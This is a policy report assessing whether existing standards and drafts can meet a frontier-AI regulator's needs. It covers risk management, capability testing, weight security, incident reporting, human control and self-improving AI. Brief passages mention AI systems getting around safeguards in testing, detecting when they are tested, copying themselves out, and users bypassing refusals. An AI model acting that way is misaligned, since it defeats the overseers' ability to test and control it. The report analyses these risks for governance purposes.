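Existing standards serve this need better than any other. The main one is ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that SC 42 published in 2023. The committee has also published ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks. NIST's risk management framework is free and covers much of the same material, and NIST has produced tables that match it to other standards. SC 42 has been preparing guidance on how to apply ISO/IEC 42001 and a standard on schemes for certifying AI. All of these documents deal with processes, and an agency can cite them if it wants companies to assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records.

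An assessor still has to know what to accept as proof, and the Appia Foundation aims to provide that guidance. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026. Its 13 initial members include Microsoft, the frontier model developers Google and OpenAI, manufacturers such as Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric, the testing company Nemko and the insurer Armilla AI (Linux Foundation, 2026).

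Appia's members plan to write free specifications in two layers. One will set out what an organisation has to do under existing standards and rules, and the other how an assessor can check it. Companies will use only the parts that apply to them, and their evidence will pass down the supply chain. For example, if a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on a large model, the model's developer can show that the model meets the relevant criteria, and the toolmaker has to show this only for what it added. This would avoid a lot of repeated testing, but a bad assessment of one popular model would end up in the files of every company that built on it.

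Appia Foundation states that meeting its specifications is "a technical result, not a legal status", so a government or an agency would have to decide what consequences that result has. Members were still drafting the specifications after the launch. They write these themselves, although Appia intends to form an advisory board with people from universities, government and civil society. The larger limitation for a frontier agency is that Appia builds on existing standards. It can turn a vague requirement into one that an assessor can check, but only where a standard already covers the hazard.

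### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The document closest to this need is SP 2400-801, a guide to measuring uplift that NIST published on 24 November 2026. Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system, for example when trying to make a weapon. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes the guide as an initial public draft and invites comments until 22 February 2027. An agency could use the finished version as the test method in its rule and set the pass mark itself.

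SC 42 is developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series of standards for testing AI that includes two parts on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The ITU has been quicker. Its members gave F.748.44 preliminary consent on 24 January 2025 and final approval 51 days later, on 16 March. The ITU has since added other evaluation standards, including F.748.77, which sets out how to prepare, run and report an assessment. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* lists security among the qualities F.748.77 covers. A formal standards body can therefore approve an AI standard within weeks once it has a text, but the ITU's standards mostly help people compare products.

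The national institutes have more relevant experience. CAISI tests models for cyber, chemical and biological risks before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the institutes of ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, and has run joint tests so that they can compare their methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities. A future standard could draw on the methods in these publications, but neither the Network nor the Forum has the authority to impose one.

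Results from different testers are hard to compare unless the testers report the same things. OpenAI has proposed that outside evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. These disclosures would be fairly easy to standardise, and an agency could require them before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

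China already has pass marks, though for a different hazard. National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, published security requirements for generative AI services in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample that it should answer. This is a real performance standard for AI, with a number and a test. But it is largely about forbidden content, including political content that other countries would want a model to discuss. It also measures whether a model refuses, and a user who gets past the refusal may find that the dangerous ability is still there. (Another Chinese committee, the counterpart of SC 42, writes more general AI standards.)

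Choosing what to put in a test may take longer than agreeing on how to run one. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) lists testing methods among the topics ready for standardisation, but lists test datasets and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or company meets a standard) among those that need more scientific work first. NIST gave the same ranking in a presentation in early 2026. The plan also warns that a standard written ahead of the science could be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". An agency could therefore probably cite a test method before it could rely on certificates that a model had passed.

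### Security of model weights

The most specific document for the need in the worked example is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit group founded in March 2025, and its technical work involves about 100 people from AI laboratories, governments and data-centre companies. Version 0.1 of the standard, published in March 2026, adds requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, which many high-security organisations already follow.

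The draft would require a laboratory to keep the weights in separate enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Only approved and signed software could run there, and a physical limit on bandwidth would slow a theft even if every other defence failed. Connections between sites would need two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. An inspector could check each of these requirements.

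However, they are mostly design requirements, so a laboratory could install everything on the list without showing that an attacker would need five years to steal the weights. The group also leaves large questions open, such as whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether long-distance connections can ever be safe from a determined state. It has not yet added measures specifically against an AI system that tries to copy itself out, although many of the defences against spies would help. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the group cautions that they do not necessarily endorse the whole text.

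NIST's work is less advanced. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan for five sets of security measures, each for a different use of AI, and covers model weights. The set for developers would be the most useful to an agency, but by October 2026 NIST had published only a concept paper and an outline of a different set, for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes a system of "moderate impact", a category for harm that is serious but not catastrophic, so an agency worried about state attackers would need stronger measures.

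Other documents cover AI security more generally. SC 42's sister committee on information security has been working on ISO/IEC 27090, and Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote a preliminary draft of an AI cybersecurity profile for NIST. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that a NIST manager hoped to issue the profile that summer. The Cloud Security Alliance, a consortium, has already finished its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which covers 18 areas of control for companies that train and distribute models. An agency could use such texts as a minimum for every developer and keep the level 5 requirements for the few models that justify the cost.

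### Reporting of serious incidents

Governments that want to share incident reports need a common form. The OECD published one in 2025 as *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, with 29 criteria for describing what happened, which system was involved and whom it harmed. SC 42 is working on a technical counterpart, ISO/IEC 25870, with NIST as editor. It would let computers exchange reports in a single format.

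NIST has also issued key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of models. These are valuable because most reporting schemes assume the product is already in use, whereas the leaders who signed the Call in September were worried about systems that had got around safeguards in testing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information on threats and vulnerabilities with each other but not with the public.

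The OECD's common form for reporting incidents does not oblige anyone to fill it in. The agency would still have to say which incidents are serious, who must report them, to whom and how quickly, as the European Union does in its own rules. These decisions are mainly about duties and deadlines and need little new science. The agency could refer to the OECD's form and write the rest itself in a few pages, so this is probably the easiest gap to fill.

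### Human control over autonomous systems

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency required an operator to be able to stop every running copy of an AI agent within five minutes in each of 1,000 trials, including trials where stopping would prevent the agent from finishing its task. No published standard seems to contain a test like this for frontier models, but several cover parts of the problem.

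SC 42 published a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 8200, in 2024. It gives designers principles and a vocabulary for handing control from a machine to a person. The committee is also working on a framework for teams of people and machines, ISO/IEC 25589. The IEEE has a standard on fail-safe design and another, IEEE 7001, on transparency. Unusually, IEEE 7001 sets measurable levels, from 0 to 5, for how well different groups of people, such as users and accident investigators, can find out what a system did and why. That would help after an accident, but an operator who can see exactly what a system is doing may still be unable to stop it.

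The AI Standards Hub's list includes a 2025 ITU standard for AI agents, F.748.46, which covers requirements and evaluation methods. The Linux Foundation has taken on TRACE, a specification for producing verifiable evidence of what an AI program did while running. Developers downloaded the software almost 135,000 times in the ten weeks after its introduction in June 2026, so at least some of them find it useful. An agency's rule could use a reliable record of this kind as evidence, but someone else would have to supply the result that the record is evidence of.

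Part of the difficulty is scientific. NIST lists the design of human-AI interaction for decision-making among the topics that need significant foundational work before anyone can standardise them. A test in which a model stops when ordered to is also weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Limits on AI that improves itself

Companies increasingly use AI models to develop the next generation of models. Giella quotes a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". None of the standards described so far would constrain this kind of self-improvement.

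The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest, because it is mainly intended for a laboratory on the verge of fully automated AI research. But it would protect that laboratory from thieves and saboteurs without limiting the research. Anthropic's safety policy also emphasizes security. The company expects to need stronger protection against state attackers if AI research accelerates dramatically, which would help keep the results from being stolen but would not slow the acceleration. In China, Committee 260's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, includes the loss of human control among its risks, but it is general guidance and has no test.

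An agency that tried to write the five-part statement for this hazard would have trouble with the third part, the required result. It could limit the share of research that AI does without human review, the computing power that unsupervised agents may use, or the size of the improvement allowed before outsiders test the new model. But a company could satisfy the first limit with reviewers who approve everything, and the second would become looser as agents learned to do more with less computing power. The third needs a reliable measure of capability, which depends on the unfinished work on testing.

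OpenAI's September proposal for standards on measuring automated research and deciding when it needs human review is a reasonable first step, because the agency needs a measurement before it can set a limit. The companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might take up this work, or the agency might do so if the developers gave it the data.

### Needs met, partly met and unmet

In the table, a need counts as met if a finished standard sets requirements that an assessor can check, and as partly met if the relevant texts are drafts or cover only some of the five parts.

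| Need | Main documents and authors | Status in late 2026 | Measurable result? | Need met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational risk management | ISO/IEC 42001 (SC 42) | Published in 2023 | No, requirements on processes only | Met, for processes |
| Dangerous-capability testing | SP 2400-801 (NIST) | Initial public draft | A method of measurement, with the limit left to decide | Partly |
| Security of model weights | SL5 Standard, version 0.1 (SL5 Task Force) | Preliminary draft | Some, mostly on design | Partly |
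| Serious-incident reporting | Common reporting framework (OECD); ISO/IEC 25870 (SC 42) | Published in 2025; in preparation | No, a common form without duties or deadlines | Partly |
| Evidence of human control | ISO/IEC TS 8200 (SC 42); IEEE 7001 (IEEE) | Published in 2024; published in 2021 | Levels of transparency, but not of control | Partly |
| Limits on self-improving AI | No standard; proposal by OpenAI | Proposed in September 2026 | No | Unmet |

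## Testing whether an existing standard is robust enough

An existing standard that seems to fit an agency's need is robust enough to rely on if it can meet that need by the deadline, and if the body responsible for it writes and maintains it by a procedure the agency can trust. A standard can meet one of these conditions without the other. Delegates from every country could agree in open session on a test that misses the hazard, and three engineers in a closed room could write an excellent test but never update it. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013), a paper by two World Trade Organization (WTO) staff members, likewise distinguishes how a body develops a standard from the standard's technical basis. The test below therefore has one part on content and one on procedure.

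### What the standard contains

Officials can check whether a standard covers the hazard by comparing it with their five-part statement of the need, but they have to read the full text. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, according to Bisconti and Galisai's *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). ISO and the IEC use the same convention. They also label each annex as normative (part of the requirements) or informative (background). If a standard addresses a hazard only in a recommendation or an informative annex, a company can ignore the hazard and still comply.

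The standard should also state a measurable result. Many AI standards do not, and Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot, because the tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards describe the methods and that a separate document for each sector set the limits. An agency for frontier models could write that separate document, so it need not reject a standard with a good method just because the standard sets no limits.

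A good method must be valid, meaning it measures the hazard itself, and repeatable, meaning different laboratories get similar results. Repeatability is difficult for AI because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories should look for stable measurements instead of identical outputs, and report how much their results vary between runs and hardware configurations.

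A standard that limits how often a model may fail is incomplete unless it also gives the number of test attempts and the number of failures allowed. The invented limit from earlier lets a model give usable help with a nerve agent in at most one of a thousand attempts. If the true rate is *p*, a tester who makes *n* independent attempts has a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n* of seeing no failure. For *p* = 0.001 this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 attempts, so 3,000 attempts without a failure would give 95% confidence that the model meets the limit. But the test would also reject many models that meet the limit, since a model with a true rate of one in 2,000, half the limit, would fail at least once in 78% of such tests.

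Making more attempts does not make a test valid. If the same script makes all 3,000 attempts, the result shows little about what a patient chemist could get out of the model. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the standard needs to specify which changes to the model require a new test.

The last question about content is whether a regulator can use the text to judge compliance against "something other than the provider's own choices." The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone proposed this question in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published in Just Security in June 2026. If the regulator can't, the company ends up writing the standard. It decides what counts as accurate enough or as adequate human review and documents the decision, and a court may later rely on this document because nothing else exists.

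Cofone's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used an algorithm to flag claims for possible fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so there was no outside limit that would have forced a correction when exceeded. The scandal had other causes, including how harshly officials reclaimed the money, but a published limit would have given outsiders grounds to object sooner.

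An agency can try Cofone's test before it commits to a standard. It could give two teams of assessors the standard and the same evidence about a real model, and have them work separately. If the teams often disagree, the wording is too loose. If both have to ask the developer what would be enough, the standard fails the test.

### How its authors write and maintain it

In 2000 the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for developing international standards. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than 20 years. According to Weiss (2016), the decision makes a standard international because of the process used to develop it, whatever the name of the body, so a consortium could produce one as well as ISO can. Weiss was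 writing for ASTM, a private American standards body that benefits from this view, but the view also suits an agency that wants to compare ISO's work with an institute's on equal terms.

**Transparency** means that a standards body announces its projects, lets outsiders see drafts in time to comment, and makes the finished standard available. The questions in a test for dangerous capabilities need an exception, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and some could help a criminal. The agency could accept secret questions if the body published how it chose them and let a national institute inspect them.

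**Openness** means that the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join on equal terms and take part at every stage. ISO formally meets this criterion, while a small network of national institutes does not, though it may still write better tests.

**Impartiality and consensus** require a procedure that does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity. An agency could learn more from the record of objections than from the final vote, because the record can show whether the committee had a good answer to an objection or simply outvoted it.

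**Effectiveness and relevance** mean that a standard serves regulatory and market needs, reflects new science, and does not distort competition. The committee also prefers performance-based standards to design-based ones. Most of this belongs to the content part, but the agency should ask whether the standards body has a way to withdraw a standard that no longer works.

**Coherence** means that standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work. This matters to an agency mainly for practical reasons. If a security standard and a testing standard define "model" differently, some systems could fall outside both.

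**The development dimension** concerns countries that are formally free to take part in setting standards but cannot afford to. Standards bodies can help them with training and technical assistance. A dangerous model would affect these countries as much as the countries that build such models, and they may also notice when a test needs equipment that only a few laboratories own.

The WTO's members wrote the principles to keep standards from blocking trade, so a safety agency needs three further checks.

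The most important criterion is independence from the regulated firms. A standard can treat all suppliers equally and still be too lax, because they may all want a lax one. Officials should find out who pays for the work, who votes, who appoints the staff and who can block a text.

The agency also needs to set a date for the next review and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a model passing the test and then causing the harm the test was meant to detect.

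Finally, there must be enough competent assessors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, addressed this when it considered accepting foreign companies' accounts prepared under international standards. Its *Concept Release* (2000) lists what has to accompany good accounting standards: independent standard setters, good auditing standards, audit firms with effective quality controls, quality assurance across the profession, and active oversight by regulators. The commission wanted to judge the standards by how people interpreted and applied them in practice.

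### What securities regulators did with an imperfect standard

Few standards will pass every item, so an agency has to know which faults it can accept. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate stock markets, faced this problem with accounting standards. In 1989 it reported that companies could raise money abroad more easily if there were internationally accepted accounting standards. It turned to the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), a private body founded by accountants' associations, instead of writing the standards itself.

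In 1993 IOSCO sent the IASC a list of what a reasonably complete set of standards had to contain. A year later it reviewed the existing standards and sorted their faults into three groups, according to its final assessment, *IASC Standards* (2000). The IASC had to correct the first group before IOSCO would consider an endorsement. Individual countries could deal with the second through their own additional requirements, and the third could wait.

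In July 1995 IOSCO and the IASC agreed on a work programme covering new or substantially revised standards in 12 areas. IOSCO attended the IASC's meetings as an observer without a vote, and its working party and members wrote more than 700 pages of comments. The working party, with members from 17 jurisdictions, began its assessment in January 1999, before the IASC had quite finished. It started with more than 850 issues raised over the years and concluded that the new standards had resolved most of them. Six of the 30 standards had no outstanding issues, and another six had only one.

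IOSCO's presidents' committee endorsed the 30 standards in Sydney on 16 May 2000. IOSCO's *A Resolution on IASC Standards* (2000) recommends that members let foreign multinational companies use them, while allowing each member to add "supplemental treatments":

- **Reconciliation.** The company shows in a footnote how its figures would change under another accounting method. One or more countries expected to require this for about 20 issues.
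- **Disclosure.** The company publishes details that the standard does not require. This applied to about 50 issues.
- **Interpretation.** The country chooses between methods that the standard permits, or settles what an unclear passage means. This also applied to about 50 issues.

Members could also waive a requirement in exceptional circumstances, and expected to do so for four issues. A company that used such a waiver could not claim to comply with the IASC's standards, so other countries were free to reject its accounts.

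One of the working party's complaints resembles Cofone's later test. An accounting standard on possible losses, such as those from lawsuits, let a company omit information if disclosing it could seriously harm the company's position in a dispute. The working party thought regulators should review the decision to omit information instead of leaving it to the company and its auditor.

The endorsement changed less than the long preparation might suggest. According to the IASC's secretary general in *On the restructuring of the IASC* (Accountancy Age), all of IOSCO's major members except the United States and Canada already accepted the standards for foreign companies without conditions. The American regulator kept its reconciliation requirement for foreign companies until 2007, so a supplementary treatment can last a long time. Bank supervisors also made their own review of the IASC's standards,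 at the request of the G7 finance ministers, rather than simply adopting IOSCO's verdict. The review was published as the Basel Committee's *Report to G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. An AI agency should expect other regulators to do the same, since a standard that suits one regulator's purpose may not suit another's.

The analogy with AI has limits. IOSCO's members could ask for a second set of figures because they had established national accounting rules to fall back on, but there is no mature national test of frontier models for an agency to fall back on. IOSCO could also take nearly five years to get from the work programme to the endorsement, and more than ten from its first report. Extra disclosure helps investors, who can decide not to buy the shares, but the people harmed by a misused model may never have had anything to do with it. Waivers are more dangerous for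 AI for the same reason. If a country waived a security requirement and a thief copied a model there, every other country would be at risk.

### Which faults an agency can repair

IOSCO's three categories of fault suit AI standards better than its timetable does. An agency can use them if it assesses each standard together with whatever the agency adds to it. For example, if the agency supplies a missing number, an outsider may be able to judge compliance with an otherwise useless standard.

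| Item | Kind | What the agency can do about a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the hazard | Pass or fail | Cite another standard for the part that is missing |
| States a measurable result | Repairable | Set the limit itself |
| Rests on a valid test method | Pass or fail | Nothing quick; look for another method or fund the research |
| Lets an outsider judge compliance | Pass or fail, after repairs | Define vague terms and specify the evidence |
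| Independence from the regulated firms | Pass or fail for limits; repairable for methods | Set the limits itself and have a national institute check the method |
| Available assessors | Pass or fail at the deadline | Use national institutes, or postpone the duty |
| Revision schedule | Repairable | Set its own review date |
| Transparency | Repairable | Negotiate access to the drafts and a free text |
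| Openness | Weighed | Consult the countries left out |
| Impartiality and consensus | Weighed | Examine the unresolved objections |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Weighed | Ask for a faster revision |
| Coherence | Repairable | State which definition or text prevails |
| Development dimension | Weighed | Pay for training and participation |

The test method is the hardest part of a standard to repair. An agency can quickly add a limit, but no limit will help if the test does not measure the hazard. Weaknesses in openness or the development dimension need not rule out a standard, because a narrow group can still write a sound test. An agency that rejected every standard with poor participation would probably have nothing to cite for the newest hazards.

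Adding up points across the 13 items would be a mistake, because a standard with an excellent procedure but an invalid test would score well on most of them without protecting anyone.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as a worked case

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and countries have since adopted it unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards did in *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). It suits organisations of any size that provide or use AI. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, and assess how its systems could affect people and society. It must also set objectives, make sure its staff are competent, keep records, audit itself, have its top management review the results, and correct problems.

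Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) has an annex of 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives. According to Mohandas, organisations "may implement" these controls to address their risks. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Another annex, Annex C, lists safety among the objectives that a company might choose, but this annex is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements.

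The content part of the test gives quite different results for two needs that an agency might have.

| Item | Need: the developer manages its risks in an orderly way | Need: proof that a model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the hazard | Yes, including oversight by top management | No, safety is an optional objective |
| States a measurable result | Partly; an auditor can check whether each process and record exists | No |
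| Rests on a valid test method | Yes, an audit of the organisation | No, auditors need not test the model |
| Lets an outsider judge compliance | Yes for the processes, no for the level of ambition | No |

The main problem is that the standard lets each developer choose its own level of ambition, since under its definitions "AI objectives are set by the organization". One developer could decide to withhold any model that helps with a nerve agent more than once in a thousand attempts, while another could tolerate once in ten. Both could assess the risk, document the decision, have their managers review it and receive the same certificate.

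An agency that uses the standard for organisational risk management can narrow this gap by listing the risks that every developer must assess, such as theft of the weights and loss of control. It could also require the certificate to cover the whole developer, including models that the company uses only internally. The certificates of Amazon's cloud division (AWS), Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA, a research institute that studies relations between Europe and the United States. The standard's stated purpose includes helping companies meet "applicable requirements", so a limit in the agency's own rules would fit into a company's existing system as one more requirement.

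In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, two officials of the German accreditation body, make a stronger case for the standard. They find that the general rules for certifying products already suit AI, but that there is no agreed way to measure a model's properties, such as a threshold above which it counts as robust. They argue that until there is one, management-system certificates are "the only trust anchor available" for complex models, because a company with a good system can at least control where it uses a model, what goes in and what comes out.

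This is a fair argument for a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool for one purpose. It is weaker for a frontier developer, whose customers use the same model for thousands of purposes, and it fails once someone has stolen the model's weights. Kuch and Kirmes also say the certificate is valuable because nothing better exists. That is a good reason to require it, but not to treat it as proof of safety.

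### Who audits the auditors

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates. Accreditation bodies, often with government authority, check that the certifiers are competent and impartial. The rules for certifiers of AI management systems are in ISO/IEC 42006, which SC 42 completed in July 2025. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI, the British standards body, says in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that auditors need specific competence criteria because the market is new.

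ISO's (2025) published table of contents indicates what an accreditor can check. The standard has clauses on conflicts of interest, on the technical knowledge auditors need and how they must demonstrate it, and on outsourcing. A normative annex covers how much time an audit must take, and another annex gives worked examples. The time requirement prevents a certifier from winning customers by promising a one-day visit. Other clauses cover surveillance after the first audit, recertification, complaints, and the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate.

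The rules in ISO/IEC 42006 make it more likely that certificates from different certifiers mean the same thing, but they don't add to what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. An auditor can follow them fully without ever trying to make the model misbehave. The company also normally chooses and pays its certifier, which creates a conflict of interest that the rules reduce but don't eliminate.

CEPA reports that the British accreditation service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, in January 2026, more than two years after SC 42 published the standard. CEPA nevertheless lists OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM among the companies that hold certificates. If an agency made certification compulsory for frontier developers, the largest ones would therefore have little new work to do and would change their behaviour little.

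ISO/IEC 42001 does reasonably well on the rest of the procedure part. It is open in principle, and countries have accepted it widely. For example, the Slovenian standards body published it as a European standard in May 2026 (SIST, 2026). It is more coherent than most AI standards because it has the same clause numbers and core definitions as ISO's other management-system standards, and a company can combine it with the ones it already uses. Companies take part in SC 42, but the national members vote, so no developer can block a text by itself.

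The standard is weaker on transparency and participation. Standards Australia sells it for about 242 Australian dollars, and ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the rules on auditors, which a citizen would also need to judge how much a certificate can be trusted. Poorer countries have had less influence on the committee than their votes suggest. If SC 42 keeps to ISO's usual five-year cycle, the next edition will arrive around the end of 2028. That pace is tolerable for rules on assigning responsibilities, which go out of date slowly, but it would be much too slow for a test of frontier models.

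ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore robust enough for organisational risk management, if the agency adds a list of risks that organisations must address and specifies what the certificate must cover. The standard does not show that a model is safe, so the agency would have to write or cite a test of the model for that purpose, and would then be relying on that test rather than on ISO/IEC 42001.

### Whether the companies' own authority would be independent

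The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could supply such tests, but in late September 2026 it was still a plan and its name was provisional. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming its chief executive.

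According to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the authority would support outside safety tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. It would also decide who is qualified to audit models and laboratories. The working group was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself, as the US government's CAISI does now.

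If the authority did everything under discussion, bodies answerable to the same three companies would write the standard, choose who may audit against it and run the tests. The agency would have no independent way to discover mistakes. Standards based on existing promises would also tend to require what the companies already do.

FINRA, the model for the plan, is a private organisation that brokers fund and that writes rules for them. But the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and must approve most changes to its rules, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and people from outside the industry outnumber industry members on its board. An authority without government oversight would lack the first safeguard, and a developer that disliked its rules could presumably leave. It might also be unable to discipline its members as FINRA can, since Stan notes that the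 authority's enforcement powers remain undefined.

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies can reasonably argue that shared tests and incident rules in early 2027 would be better than waiting for Washington, and that an industry body could later come under public supervision. Three experts wrote in July, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, that the success of a FINRA-style body would depend on design choices then being made. Government oversight was one of those choices, and the companies have since had to plan without it.

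Critics doubt that the industry can regulate itself. In September Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam. Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel concerns a different danger, that the authority could set requirements only the largest companies can afford, such as tests that cost millions of dollars. The agency would have to check for both faults, because a standard can be lax about a hazard and still burden small developers with paperwork.

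The authority, as planned in September, would fail the independence test for any text that sets an acceptable level of risk or specifies who may audit. An agency could still use the authority's test methods if a national institute repeated the tests and got the same results. It could also use the authority's incident form after deciding for itself which incidents companies must report. The companies could improve this result before the launch by giving outsiders most of the votes, replacing voluntary contributions with a fixed levy, and letting a public body approve the rules. An international agency could be that public body, but so far its members would probably not include the country where all three companies have their headquarters.

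## Referring to another body's standard

An agency that has found a robust enough standard still has to give it force in its own rules. The wording of the reference determines which edition counts, how much of the standard applies, whether companies may comply in some other way, and what the agency adds.

### The forms of reference

A dated reference fixes one edition of a standard. Standards bodies put the year after a colon, so "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" means only the December 2023 edition. Without the year, the reference is normally undated and automatically follows every later edition. American federal agencies must use dated references, because their rules may incorporate only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved.

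An agency that refers to a standard can make it mandatory or accept it as one way to comply. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls the second option a "sufficient-but-not-necessary condition". Under that option, the agency must write its own requirement for the standard to satisfy, and it needs staff who can judge the alternatives that companies propose. This flexibility is useful in computer security, where a company may find a better defence than the one in the standard. It is riskier in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a developer may choose a lenient test and nobody can compare results from different tests.

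The ICC, which represents businesses, wants governments to treat conformity with a standard as sufficient. It argues that a cited standard can explain how to meet a regulation but "cannot extend regulation". That is true if the regulation has its own requirement, but a mandatory reference makes the cited text the requirement, so every "shall" in it becomes law.

An agency can also cite only part of a standard. It might take a test method and leave out a clause that lets the developer decide when to use that method. But the clauses of a standard often depend on each other and on other documents. ISO/IEC 42001 takes much of its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, so an agency that cited clauses on risk from ISO/IEC 42001 would also need the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989.

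Most AI standards don't set a limit, so an agency will often want to cite one and add requirements, as securities regulators did with the international accounting standards. It should put the additions in its own rules and leave the cited text unchanged. If it edited the standard itself, companies would have to follow two versions of the same document, and certifiers accredited for the original could not simply certify the new one.

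### Two model clauses

Suppose an agency wants frontier developers to manage their risks in an orderly way, a need for which ISO/IEC 42001 is robust enough. It could write either of these clauses:

> **Clause A.** A developer of a frontier model shall hold a valid certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The certificate shall cover every frontier model that the developer trains or uses. The developer's risk assessment shall address the theft of model weights and the loss of human control.

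> **Clause B.** A developer of a frontier model shall identify, assess and reduce the risks that the model poses to the public. A developer that conforms to the current edition of ISO/IEC 42001 meets this requirement. A developer may also meet this requirement by other means if the developer shows that they are at least as effective.

Clause A is a dated and mandatory reference with added requirements. Clause B is undated and makes the standard one accepted way to comply.

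| Situation | Under clause A | Under clause B |
|---|---|---|
| A developer has an excellent system of its own but no certificate | It breaks the rule | It complies if it can show that its system is as effective |
| SC 42 publishes a stricter edition | Nothing changes until the agency amends the clause | Developers that rely on the standard must follow the new edition at once |
| SC 42 drops a requirement from the new edition | The requirement stays binding | Developers may ignore it |
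| A developer that conforms to the standard has never considered the theft of its weights | It breaks the rule | It probably complies, because the standard lets developers choose many of their own priorities |

Clause A is easier to enforce, since an inspector can check the certificate and the list of risks. Under clause B, the agency and a developer could argue for months about whether a system is "at least as effective". But clause B would still work if SC 42 stopped maintaining the standard, because the duty to reduce risks does not depend on it. An agency could also combine the two, for instance by using a dated reference but allowing other means of compliance.

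### When a dated reference goes out of date

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) shows how much an agency can gain from existing standards at the start, and what it can lose later. The law that created OSHA gave it two years to turn existing consensus and federal standards into binding rules without the usual hearings. OSHA did so on 29 May 1971, a month after the law took effect. It adopted about 400 limits on chemicals in workplace air from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional association, and some 20 more from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The new regulator thus had limits for hundreds of substances almost immediately, whereas writing them one by one would have taken decades.

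The association kept revising its list, but most of OSHA's limits from 1971 are still in force. OSHA still allows an average of 50 parts per million of carbon monoxide over a working day, as the 1968 list did, while the association has since halved its limit to 25. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by tightening 212 limits and adding 164 new ones in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that workers faced a significant risk and that industry could feasibly meet the new limit. OSHA went back to updating limits individually. It now publishes newer limits from other bodies alongside its own and tells employers that many of its own are outdated.

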